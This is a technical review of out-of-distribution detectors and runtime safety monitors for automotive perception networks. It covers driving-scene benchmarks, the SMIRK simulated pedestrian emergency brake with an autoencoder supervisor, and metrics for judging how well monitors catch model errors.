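In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify model errors in whole street scenes, meaning pixels to which the network had assigned the wrong class. The images contained no specially labelled unknown objects.

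They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset recorded mainly in German cities, and calculated the distance from each pixel's softmax output. They defined risk as 1 − IoU, where IoU (intersection over union) is the overlap between a class's predicted and correct areas divided by the total area the two cover. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that remain after the detector rejects the most distant ones. As an example safety requirement, they assumed a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%. The table gives the range across the three networks.

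| Test images | IoU before rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new German cities | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | 0.06–0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | 0.01–0.2% |

The detector became less reliable on the same images where the networks did. To meet the risk limit, it had to reject hardly any pixels on Cityscapes but over 99% on the American images, where the networks made far more errors. For one network, stricter rejection increased the risk on several datasets because the detector rejected correct pixels before wrong ones.

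Some of the decline comes from the datasets. A2D2 divides certain classes more finely than Cityscapes, such as by labeling cobblestones separately, and some BDD100K cameras point in a different direction. But Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately for each image, which they call infeasible in operation, so a real car would probably do worse. They also note that rejecting a pixel does not remove the danger, since what is there is still unknown and the car has to proceed with caution.

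### Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

Fishyscapes was the first public benchmark for finding unknown objects in street scenes pixel by pixel. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, built it from three kinds of test image:

- FS Static consists of 1,000 Cityscapes images with pasted objects from twelve classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows, sofas and boats.
- FS Web uses objects from recent internet pictures, with a new set every three months.
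- FS Lost & Found has 275 real images of small obstacles on German streets and car parks.

The organisers keep the test labels secret and run each submitted program themselves. They rank detectors by AP and left out AUROC because unfamiliar pixels are rare.

The early results were poor. Maximum softmax reached an AP of 12.9% on FS Static and 1.8% on FS Lost & Found, where its false alarm rate was 45% when it caught 95% of the obstacle pixels (FPR95). A nearest-neighbour detector reached 44.0% and 3.5%. A network trained with a special loss had the best AP on the real images of FS Lost & Found, 34.3%, but its FPR95 was even worse than that of softmax. Its IoU on ordinary Cityscapes images also fell from 80% to 71%, so using it as a monitor would have weakened the perception function.

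Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) created *SegmentMeIfYouCan* to provide more varied real images. Its anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21, has 100 pictures from the web with 26 types of unusual object, including animals and unknown vehicles. An object can appear anywhere in the picture and cover up to 40% of it. The obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, has 327 pictures from Switzerland and Germany with 31 types of obstacle, such as stuffed toys, sledges and tree stumps. The obstacles are much smaller than the anomalies, and only pixels on the road count towards the score.

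Methods from image classification did badly here too. On the anomaly track, maximum softmax had an AP of 28.0% and an FPR95 of 72.0%, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AP of 20.0% and an FPR95 of 87.0%. The best early detector, a network trained to give uncertain predictions on auxiliary outliers, reached an AP of about 85% on both tracks. Its FPR95 was 15.0% on the anomaly track and 0.8% on the obstacle track.

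### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Detectors have improved greatly since then. The table gives AP followed by FPR95, both in percent. Its recent figures come from a comparison in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), which also introduces a detector of that name. The comparison also includes the recent detectors UNO, MultiShiftSeg and OoDDINO.

| Detector | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | FS Lost & Found |
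|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 1.8 / 44.8 |
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 0.07 | – |
| OoDDINO | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 | – |
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

On FS Static, LARAD has an AP of 98.0% and an FPR95 of 0.04%. Detectors can now do well without auxiliary outliers, although those trained with outliers still lead overall. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses a model trained on images and text, reports an AP of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track without auxiliary outliers.

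No detector is best on every benchmark. PixOOD is far ahead on FS Lost & Found, but on the anomaly track it flags more than half of the familiar pixels when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Detecting small objects on a plain road is a different problem from detecting large objects in varied scenery, so a good score on one is weak evidence of good performance on the other.

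Speed has also been an obstacle. PixOOD originally processed about four images per second on an embedded computer of the kind a vehicle might carry, even with a smaller network and downscaled images. De Martino and colleagues raised this to 75, well above their target of 25. But they measured speed on images 640 pixels wide and accuracy on Lost & Found at the full width of 2,048 pixels, so their results do not show that the detector can find small road obstacles at 75 images per second.

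### Pasted objects and familiar outliers

An object pasted into a photograph can have unnatural edges, colours or lighting, and a detector may respond to these. Blum and colleagues saw signs of this when they improved the blending of the objects in FS Web between March and June 2019. The AP of one detector, which estimates how common a feature vector is in the training data, fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while the AP of maximum softmax stayed at about 18%.

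Auxiliary outliers create a related problem. Many developers take them from COCO, a large photo collection, and paste them into street scenes for training. COCO contains all twelve kinds of object in the FS Static test, so a network can get an excellent score by learning what cows and sofas look like, without being able to recognise kinds of object it has never seen. Blum and colleagues had warned that these two abilities are hard to distinguish with a benchmark, and advised against training on known outliers.

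Mu and colleagues add that pasted objects teach a network to look for unusual textures. Such a network may overlook a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the lane, because similar objects stand beside the road in ordinary pictures. Mu and colleagues made over 6,000 training images in which objects from Cityscapes appear on the road. Training on these images raised LARAD's AP on the older RoadAnomaly dataset from 92.1% to 94.1%. The detector still gave false alarms for a carriage and distant mountains. Mu and colleagues attribute its weaker result on FS Lost & Found to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small obstacles.

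### Whole objects and distant obstacles

A pixel-level metric gives large objects more weight than small ones. In a test with one obstacle of 9,600 pixels and ten of 50 pixels each, a detector that found only the large one would catch 95.05% of the obstacle pixels. That is enough to reach the 95% true positive rate at which FPR95 is measured, even though the detector would miss ten of the eleven obstacles.

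Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions. An obstacle counts as found if the overlap between the flagged and the correct area exceeds a limit, with an adjustment for flagged regions that cover several obstacles. At the most lenient limit, 25%, the best early detector on the obstacle track missed 136 of 388 obstacles and flagged 151 false regions, although its FPR95 was only 0.8%. The pixel score alone therefore cannot show how many obstacles the car would notice. Comparing the two measures is a little unfair, because the object count uses a different threshold and a car might brake in time even if the detector flagged only a corner of the obstacle. RWTH Aachen's *OoDIS* (2024) extends the idea by relabelling images from both benchmarks so that researchers can count separate objects.

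False alarms are just as hard to picture from a pixel score. In a two-megapixel image of which the road fills 39%, an FPR95 of 0.07% amounts to an average of about 550 false-positive pixels per frame. These could form a false obstacle of 23 by 23 pixels in every frame, or a much larger one in a few frames. A false obstacle in every frame would make a driving function unusable if every alarm triggered braking.

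Distant obstacles are harder to detect because they cover fewer pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box 30 centimetres wide at a distance of 100 metres is 6 pixels wide. A car travelling at 100 km/h would reach it in 3.6 seconds. The standard evaluation on the obstacle track discards flagged regions of fewer than 50 pixels, so a detection that marked exactly this box would not count. If the car first shrinks the image from 2,048 to 640 pixels wide to save time, the box is only 2 pixels wide.

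### Scenery, weather and benchmark tuning

Many benchmarks score detectors only on the road area. De Martino and colleagues tested the effect of this restriction by running their version of PixOOD on 1,203 Lost & Found images. Within the road area, it had an AP of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8%. On the full images, the AP fell to 0.2% and the FPR95 rose to 70.5%, because the detector also flagged a lot of harmless scenery.

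The second result probably exaggerates the problem. According to Blum and colleagues, the original dataset labels only the obstacles and, roughly, the road, so an alarm for an unfamiliar object beside the road would count as false. A car could also ignore alarms outside the road, but it would then have to identify the road correctly. If the perception network mistakes an obstacle for part of the sidewalk, the car may ignore the alarm for that obstacle.

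Weather and road surfaces cause false alarms too. The RoadAnomaly dataset, unlike Cityscapes, includes villages, mountains, snow, fog and night scenes. *ATTA* (2023) reports that earlier detectors often mistook these changes for anomalies. On the obstacle track, which has various road surfaces, one early detector flagged nearly 11,000 false regions in 327 images, about 34 per image. Chan and colleagues also collected 85 images at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their main results because the conditions differed too much from the training data. A driver would want the monitor to work in those conditions, unless the operational design domain excludes them.

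Finally, researchers have developed detectors against the same few hundred images for years. Hidden labels prevent them from training directly on the answers, but a team can still keep the design that happens to score best. Chan and colleagues warn of this and state that their benchmark cannot certify a system for real-world use. The benchmark is also too small to show that a detector meets the miss rate of at most 0.05% required in the previous section's BMW example. If a detector found all 388 obstacles, and they were a random sample of those on real roads, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.8%. Even that bound would not apply to real roads, because the organisers chose the toys and sledges by hand.

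### Moving a detector to another country

To measure the effect of a new environment directly, researchers need to compare detectors trained in different places on the same test images. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues made this possible with ISSU, a dataset from crowded Indian roads presented in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. It has about 3,400 training images, 980 still test images and 1,140 test frames from dashcam videos. The unknown objects include animals, road barricades, piles of sand and deep potholes, all on the road or within two metres of it. The evaluation ignores objects smaller than 7 by 7 pixels.

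The team trained two versions of several detectors, one on Indian images and one on Cityscapes, then tested both on the Indian still images. The versions of RbA and UNO used here were also trained with auxiliary outliers. RbA flags pixels that fit no known class. The table lists, in order, AP, FPR95 and the share of unfamiliar pixels detected at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Detector | Trained on Indian roads | Trained on Cityscapes |
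|---|---|---|
| RbA | 79.1 / 3.9 / 95.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 / 78.9 |
| UNO | 71.4 / 3.0 / 96.9 | 55.5 / 92.9 / 79.1 |
| PixOOD | 20.3 / 39.4 / 50.9 | 11.4 / 73.7 / 33.2 |

With European training data, UNO flagged 93% of the harmless pixels when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, it flagged only 2%. At a fixed false alarm rate of 5%, the decline is smaller but still serious, with the miss rate rising from 3% to 21%.

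Training on local data did not make UNO reliable on footage from another camera. On the dashcam videos, which have lower image quality, the version trained on Indian roads had an AP of 30.4% and an FPR95 of 89.7%. RbA had a better FPR95, 29.4%, but its AP was only 37.7%. The videos differ from the still images in more than the camera, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the poor results.

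## SMIRK: an emergency brake with an out-of-distribution detector

Benchmarks test an OOD detector on its own, but a carmaker also needs to know how the detector changes the behaviour of a driving function. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) test SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake from a Swedish research project, with and without an OOD detector. They also published the source code, the data and a complete safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

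### The supervisor studies behind SMIRK

The idea came from earlier work on "supervisors", monitors that compare a network's input with its training data. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) envisaged a supervisor that switches to a "safe track", a simpler function without machine learning, when the input is too unfamiliar. In one experiment, they trained an autoencoder on simulated images of a sunny motorway. It separated these images perfectly from foggy ones and from city streets, with an AUROC of 1. The foggy images were copies of the sunny test images with fog added, so this was an easy test. The researchers also asked whether using one neural network to supervise another improves safety at all.

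Two further studies used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) tested supervisors after every tenth round of training. More accurate classifiers were generally easier to supervise, but the share of missed outliers rose again for the most accurate ones. The team attributes this rise partly to overfitting, where a network adapts too closely to its training images.

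Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, found that the supervisors' AUROC varied by as much as 10% on one set of unfamiliar images and 20% on another, among versions of the classifiers whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A carmaker that retrains a perception network would therefore have to test its supervisor again, even if the network's accuracy has hardly changed. For one classifier, all three supervisors did worse than guessing at recognising random noise.

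### From hazard analysis to a requirement

SMIRK's one top-level safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a workshop, the developers identified two ways it could fail. It could miss a pedestrian, or brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking.

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, an earlier paper on SMIRK's design, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) concluded that ghost braking was the main hazard, since the car behind may run into one that brakes without reason. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but considered the situation highly controllable because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as somewhat less severe, but saw no chance for the driver to counteract it.

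The developers then split the top-level requirement in two. For the "if" part, the system must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is under four seconds. For the "only if" part, it must "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". SMIRK has an OOD detector because of this second requirement. The requirement covers false positives that are also unfamiliar, but the detector measures only unfamiliarity, so a real pedestrian in unfamiliar clothes may also trigger it.

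The ranking of the hazards depends on the driver being attentive. An emergency brake is most useful when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian and is therefore unlikely to make up for a missed detection. But a driver whose emergency brake does not react is no worse off than one without the system, as long as the driver does not rely on it. This argument supports the ranking for SMIRK, which only assists the driver, but would not support it for a Level 3 system, where the driver may look away.

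### One braking decision, step by step

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately narrow. It covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one upright pedestrian.

1. The radar detects an object, and SMIRK calculates the time to collision from the relative speed. It continues only if the result is under four seconds. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 metres in that time.
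2. YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian and draws a box around any that it finds. SMIRK accepts a box if its confidence score is at least 0.448.
3. If YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, the autoencoder examines the contents of the box and rejects them if they differ too much from the training images.
4. A set of simple rules looks for physical impossibilities, such as a pedestrian who is flying.
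5. If the combined result is still confident enough, SMIRK brakes with full force.

The autoencoder examines only the boxes that YOLOv5 has reported as pedestrians, and it can only accept or reject them. It can therefore prevent ghost braking, but it cannot recover a pedestrian that YOLOv5 missed, and each time it rejects a real pedestrian it creates a new miss. A false alarm in SMIRK cancels the emergency braking, whereas in most monitors it reduces availability.

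### How the autoencoder recognises novelty

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. SMIRK's list has 1,024 numbers, about one thirtieth of the input, so the encoder can't copy every pixel. During training, the encoder learns to keep the features that vary among pictures of pedestrians, while the decoder learns to fill in what the pictures have in common. With an unfamiliar object, the encoder may discard important details and the decoder may fill in the wrong ones, which makes the approximation worse.

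The reconstruction error e measures the difference between the n pixel values x of the input and the values x′ of the copy:

e = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)²

SMIRK rejects an object if e exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.06 per value. Borg and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the value where the number of rejected validation samples equalled the number of outliers, which were cylinders. So although the autoencoder learns from familiar images, its developers needed examples of unfamiliar objects to set the threshold.

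Borg and colleagues also had to choose which part of the image to give the autoencoder. Given the whole image, it showed promise at detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed the total error too little because most of the picture was background. They then tried several ways of cutting out the detected object, and stretching the contents of its bounding box to a standard shape worked best. The final version can reject a cone, but it no longer checks the rest of the scene for signs that the car has left its ODD.

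At close range, the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images, and they switch the check off for objects less than 10 metres away. They also apply the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so SMIRK keeps ignoring an object after the autoencoder has rejected it. This prevents a cone from triggering the brake in a later frame, but a single wrong rejection can also stop SMIRK from braking for a real pedestrian.

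### Results with and without the autoencoder

The simulator offered eight human figures and five basic shapes. Borg and colleagues divided them into separate sets so that the networks would not meet the same figure in training and testing:

- The development data contained a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual, a businessman and the cylinder.
- The internal test data contained a woman in casual clothes, a man in business casual, the sphere and the cone.
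- The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, the cube and the pyramid.

Engineers from Infotiv, a project partner that had not helped develop the networks, led the tests on the verification data. The requirements allowed at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres and at most 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres.

| Test | YOLOv5 alone | With autoencoder |
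|---|---|---|
| Internal: false positives within 80 m (105,588 images) | 444 (0.42%) | 13 (0.012%) |
| Internal: missed pedestrians within 50 m (61,845 images) | 173 (0.28%) | 193 (0.31%) |
| Verification: false positives within 80 m (158,066 images) | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Verification: missed pedestrians within 50 m (92,592 images) | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |

The autoencoder brought SMIRK's false positive rate from above the limit to well below it in both tests, and with it SMIRK accepted no basic shape as a pedestrian. The remaining 13 false positives in the internal test were real pedestrians, counted as errors because the predicted box overlapped too little with the correct one (an IoU below 0.5). Braking for them would have been right.

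The internal test suggests that the autoencoder's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It caused only 21 additional misses over all distances, and 16 of these were pedestrians at the edge of the image, whom the camera may have seen only in part.

### The road worker

The results on the verification data are less favourable. The autoencoder removed 307 false positives within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 images in which YOLOv5 had correctly found a pedestrian, about nine new misses for every false positive removed. All of these misses occurred within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time for anyone else to react.

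Borg and colleagues report that the autoencoder added 13 misses for the woman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the man. The only man in the verification data was the road worker. The autoencoder probably rejected him more often because he looked different from the three figures in the development data, who wore casual or business clothes. If so, it correctly flagged him as unfamiliar, but SMIRK wrongly treated this as evidence that he was not a person.

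The average miss rate of 3.2% hides how badly this affected the worker. Every pedestrian figure went through the same 616 scenarios, so about 29,000 images should show him within 50 metres. SMIRK therefore missed him in roughly 9% of them, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues apply the limit to the whole data set and, separately, to the child, for whom the miss rate was 0.81%. They call the child's images the most troublesome part of the data. This was true for YOLOv5 alone, but not for pedestrians close to the car once the autoencoder was switched on.

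Another requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five images, SMIRK must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one of the five. YOLOv5 alone broke this rule in 0.13% of the sequences, and the combined system broke it in 2.3%. Borg and colleagues count the requirement as satisfied because the limit in their results table is 3%. The limit in the original wording is 1%, which YOLOv5 meets alone but not with the autoencoder added.

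### Tests of the complete brake

Frame counts do not show whether the car stops in time, so Borg and colleagues also ran SMIRK through complete encounters in the simulator. They selected 25 of 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, starting position, direction, speed and other conditions, so that every pair of values was covered. They chose 13 more scenarios with basic shapes in the same way, then repeated the tests with the numerical settings randomly changed by up to 10%.

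SMIRK braked in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and SMIRK barely slowed the car before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK cut the speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. It never braked for a shape. Processing an image took a median of 22 milliseconds and at most 52, fast enough for the required ten images per second.

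Four of the 25 scenarios featured the road worker, and SMIRK braked in all of them. This is compatible with a miss rate of 9% per image. If the autoencoder independently rejected him in 9% of encounters, SMIRK would still brake all four times with a probability of about two-thirds. The radar results are also uncertain. Borg and colleagues gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, very simple one, and acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the outcome.

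### Why 97% is not a diagnostic coverage

In the internal test, the autoencoder removed 431 of 444 false positives within 80 metres (97.1%). In the verification test, it removed 307 of 330 (93.0%). These percentages cannot be compared with the ISO 26262 thresholds for medium (90%) and high (99%) diagnostic coverage of hardware, because diagnostic coverage is a share of a failure rate and the tests did not measure a failure rate on the road.

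The developers decided how often shapes appeared in the test images. The published totals imply that only 1,000 of the 139,526 internal test images came from scenarios with shapes, and that YOLOv5 produced 688 false positives in those images. With ten times as many such images, the rate of false positives within 80 metres would have risen from 0.42% to nearly 4%. Neither rate measures how often a car on a real country road would encounter something that YOLOv5 mistakes for a person.

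The list of novel objects was also short. Borg and colleagues picked the five shapes from the simulator's catalogue as examples of what SMIRK might have to reject, and used one of them, the cylinder, during development. Real roads have deer, road signs, rubbish bags and posters of people, some of which look far more like pedestrians than a cube does. Borg and colleagues recognise this weakness. Their simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, and the background hardly changes apart from moving clouds.

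The tests also included only four shapes that were new to the networks, and hundreds of images of one cone are not independent tests. The autoencoder rejected all four shapes. Even if they were a random sample of all the objects that could cause ghost braking, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the autoencoder rejects more than 47% of such objects.

Coverage also does not account for the harm a monitor causes. This matters little for a lockstep comparator but a great deal for SMIRK. A coverage figure of 93% for the verification test would leave out the 2,762 correct detections that the autoencoder rejected.

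The two networks are not independent either. Both were trained on the same three figures and use the same camera image, and the autoencoder receives only the part that YOLOv5 has selected. The question from 2019 about one network supervising another therefore remains open. But the results show that a second network can reject objects that the first wrongly accepted, at least when the objects are simple shapes.

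### From the simulator to real images

Borg and colleagues built the safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine learning component is safe. The method requires 34 documents, including the system requirements and a log of erroneous behaviour. For SMIRK, they link the ghost-braking hazard to a requirement, the requirement to the autoencoder, and the autoencoder to test results. They conclude that their evidence is sufficient to show that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe within its ODD. The tests support that conclusion for ghost braking caused by the chosen shapes, but are evidence against it for pedestrians who look different from those in the development data.

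The same group has since moved to real images. Henriksson's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, recommends testing outlier detectors in more real-world scenarios. The thesis includes both the SMIRK work and the study of Mahalanobis distance described earlier.

When SMIRK's autoencoder flags a detected pedestrian as out-of-distribution, the car continues as if no pedestrian were there. In the Mahalanobis study, by contrast, a rejected prediction is a reason for caution. Henriksson and colleagues also recommend that developers identify the conditions in which the network performs badly, then improve the network or add safety measures for those conditions. If neither works, they recommend removing those conditions from the ODD.

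## The perfect-detector experiment: novelty, errors and safety metrics

The road worker whom SMIRK's autoencoder rejected probably did look unfamiliar, but the network's output was right. Networks also get ordinary inputs wrong. To measure how much this mismatch between unfamiliarity and error matters, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* how many of a network's errors an OOD detector would catch if it recognised every unfamiliar input.

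### A simulated perfect detector

The team knew which test images came from the familiar dataset, so they could simulate a perfect detector without building one. They rejected every unfamiliar image, kept every familiar one, and counted the model errors among the rejected images.

The familiar data came from three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The team combined each collection with nine unfamiliar sets:

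- Three sets contained new classes, such as house numbers for a network that knows only the CIFAR-10 classes.
- Three sets contained the familiar test images under changed conditions, either brighter, blurred or pixelated.
- Three sets contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to make the network fail.

Testing two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, on these 27 sets gave 54 tests. In the median test with new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the errors. It caught a smaller share under changed conditions and attacks.

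Guérin and colleagues report that one ResNet classifies 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 55.2% after their brightness is tripled. It therefore makes 630 errors on the 10,000 original images and 4,480 on the 10,000 brightened ones. The perfect detector rejects all the brightened images, which catches 88% of all the errors. It misses the 630 errors on the original images, which is a loss of safety, and discards 5,520 correct answers, which is a loss of availability. New classes cause no such loss of availability, because a network cannot correctly name a class it does not have.

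The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is also unclear. When the brightness only doubles, the network still classifies 80% of the images correctly, and a researcher could reasonably count these images as either familiar or OOD. If the test images have labels, it is much easier to decide whether an output is wrong.

The figure of 93% also depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If a share π of the inputs belongs to new classes and the network has an error rate e on familiar inputs, the perfect detector catches this share of all errors:

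π / (π + (1 − π) × e)

With a 7% error rate on familiar images and equal numbers of familiar and new images, a perfect detector of new classes catches 93% of the errors. If only 1% of the images are new, it catches 13%. Unknown objects are rare on most roads, so such a detector could miss most of a perception network's errors there, though the errors it did catch might be among the more dangerous ones.

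None of these tests used driving data, and each image needed only one label. No replication on driving data appears to have been published. The closest evidence is the Mahalanobis study described earlier, in which a real detector separated correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones well in new German cities but poorly in the United States and Israel.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed when they counted model errors instead of unfamiliar images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which checks whether the network's internal values stay within the ranges seen in training, caught the most errors but did not stand out in the OOD ranking. A carmaker who picks a monitor from an OOD benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one. Ignoring the training images that the network had misclassified raised Outside-the-Box's average share of errors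 caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of justified alarms stayed at 68%.

### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a team that includes Guérin, propose separate monitors for separate tasks:

- An ODD monitor checks written rules, such as limits on speed or position, often with data from other sensors.
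- An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data before the network processes it.
- A model-error monitor looks for signs of a wrong output in the network's internal values, its confidence or its results.

Under these definitions, softmax, energy and the Mahalanobis distance between feature vectors are model-error monitors, although most researchers call them OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues argue that an alarm based on the network's internal values can mean either that the image is unusual or that the network has made an error on it. They want developers to judge such monitors only by the model errors they catch.

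The team tested one monitor of each kind on a small version of YOLOv5 that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against a permitted approach path. The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail, and rejected an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training data. The model-error monitor was a variant of Outside-the-Box. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data.

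### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To compare these monitors, Dario and colleagues used three metrics from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. The metrics rest on two scores for what happens after a perception output. S measures how safe the outcome is, and M measures how well the vehicle carries out its task. If f is the network, m its monitor and f* a network that makes no errors, the averages (E) over the operational design domain are:

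Safety gain = E[S(f, m) − S(f)]

Residual hazard = E[S(f*) − S(f, m)]

Availability cost = E[M(f) − M(f, m)]

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to E[S(f*) − S(f)], the hazard without any monitor. This sum must be the same for every monitor tested with the same network and data, so readers can use it to check published results. Safety gain can be negative if the monitor's interventions do more harm than good.

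Nobody can predict exactly what a vehicle will do after every possible output, so researchers simplify the scores. Dario and colleagues treat each image separately and count it as hazardous if the network makes any error on it. For n images, the formulas become:

Safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / n

Residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / n

Availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n

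The simplified safety gain cannot be negative. It would therefore not show the harm that SMIRK's autoencoder does when it rejects a real pedestrian.

The runway network made an error on 20.2% of the images. In the table, the last two columns follow from the published metrics.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
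| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 21% | 23% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19% | 20% |
| Model error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 41% | 48% |

The network was wrong on about 447 images. Together, the three monitors caught 215 of these and missed 232, and they also rejected 688 images that the network got right.

A monitor that rejected 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so catching 48% is a modest improvement. The OOD monitor alone did hardly better than chance, while the model-error monitor did about twice as well. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images.

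The results changed when the team damaged the images. With medium noise, the OOD monitor rejected every image and so caught every error, while the model-error monitor caught only 6%. Dario and colleagues explain that the model-error monitor depends on the network, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too. But the OOD monitor caught only 16% of the errors under one medium-strength blur. In medium fog it rejected 79% of the images, although the network was right on 74% of them. Dario and colleagues accept many false alarms on damaged images because such images are rare in practice, but they still conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical systems.

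### A fuzzy monitor for driving images

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applied the same metrics to road scenes. Its monitor learns human-readable rules describing the conditions in which an object detector tends to fail. The rules are fuzzy, meaning that an image can partly match a condition. The inputs are the weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as contrast.

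The monitor learned ten groups of conditions from 6,127 images in the BDD100K dataset. It rated the detector, a large version of YOLOv5, as unreliable in two of them: certain dark city streets at night and certain overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues excluded these two groups from the ODD and tested the monitor on the remaining validation images, about 2,300.

They first counted every missed object as an error. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.018 and a residual hazard of 0.397, so it caught about 4% of the errors. Its availability cost was only 0.014.

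They then counted only missed cars in a region ahead of the vehicle, where a miss could lead to a collision with a stopped car. The safety gain was zero, the residual hazard 0.005 and the availability cost 0.032, so the monitor rejected about 3% of the images and caught none of the dangerous misses. A neural network in the same role caught about 85% of these misses but rejected 77% of all images.

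Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the restricted ODD, which leaves a monitor little to improve, but they still conclude that their monitor can enhance safety without compromising availability. The result for dangerous misses supports only the claim about availability, and it is based on roughly a dozen dangerous images. The sum of safety gain and residual hazard should be constant, but it ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057 across the monitors, so the comparison between them is approximate.

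### The risk-coverage curve

Each of these results is for a monitor at one threshold. Henriksson instead varies the threshold and plots the remaining risk (1 − IoU) against coverage, the share of labelled pixels that the monitor accepts.

An engineer can choose a risk limit and see how much coverage remains. For one segmentation network on its own Cityscapes training images, the risk without a monitor is about 14%. The monitor has to reject 38% of the pixels to reduce the risk to 5%, and no threshold reduces it to 2%.

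The curve can also show how far a network falls short of a requirement in a new environment. On the American and Israeli images, Henriksson and colleagues found that even the best network could keep half of the pixels only if the risk limit rose from 15% to 28.6%.

The runway test gives one point on a similar curve, with errors counted per image. With all three monitors together, coverage was 59% and risk was 17.7%. Guerin and colleagues object that these measures do not show when a wrong rejection is itself dangerous, so their own safety score includes the consequences of rejection.

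### One real alarm in about 5,000

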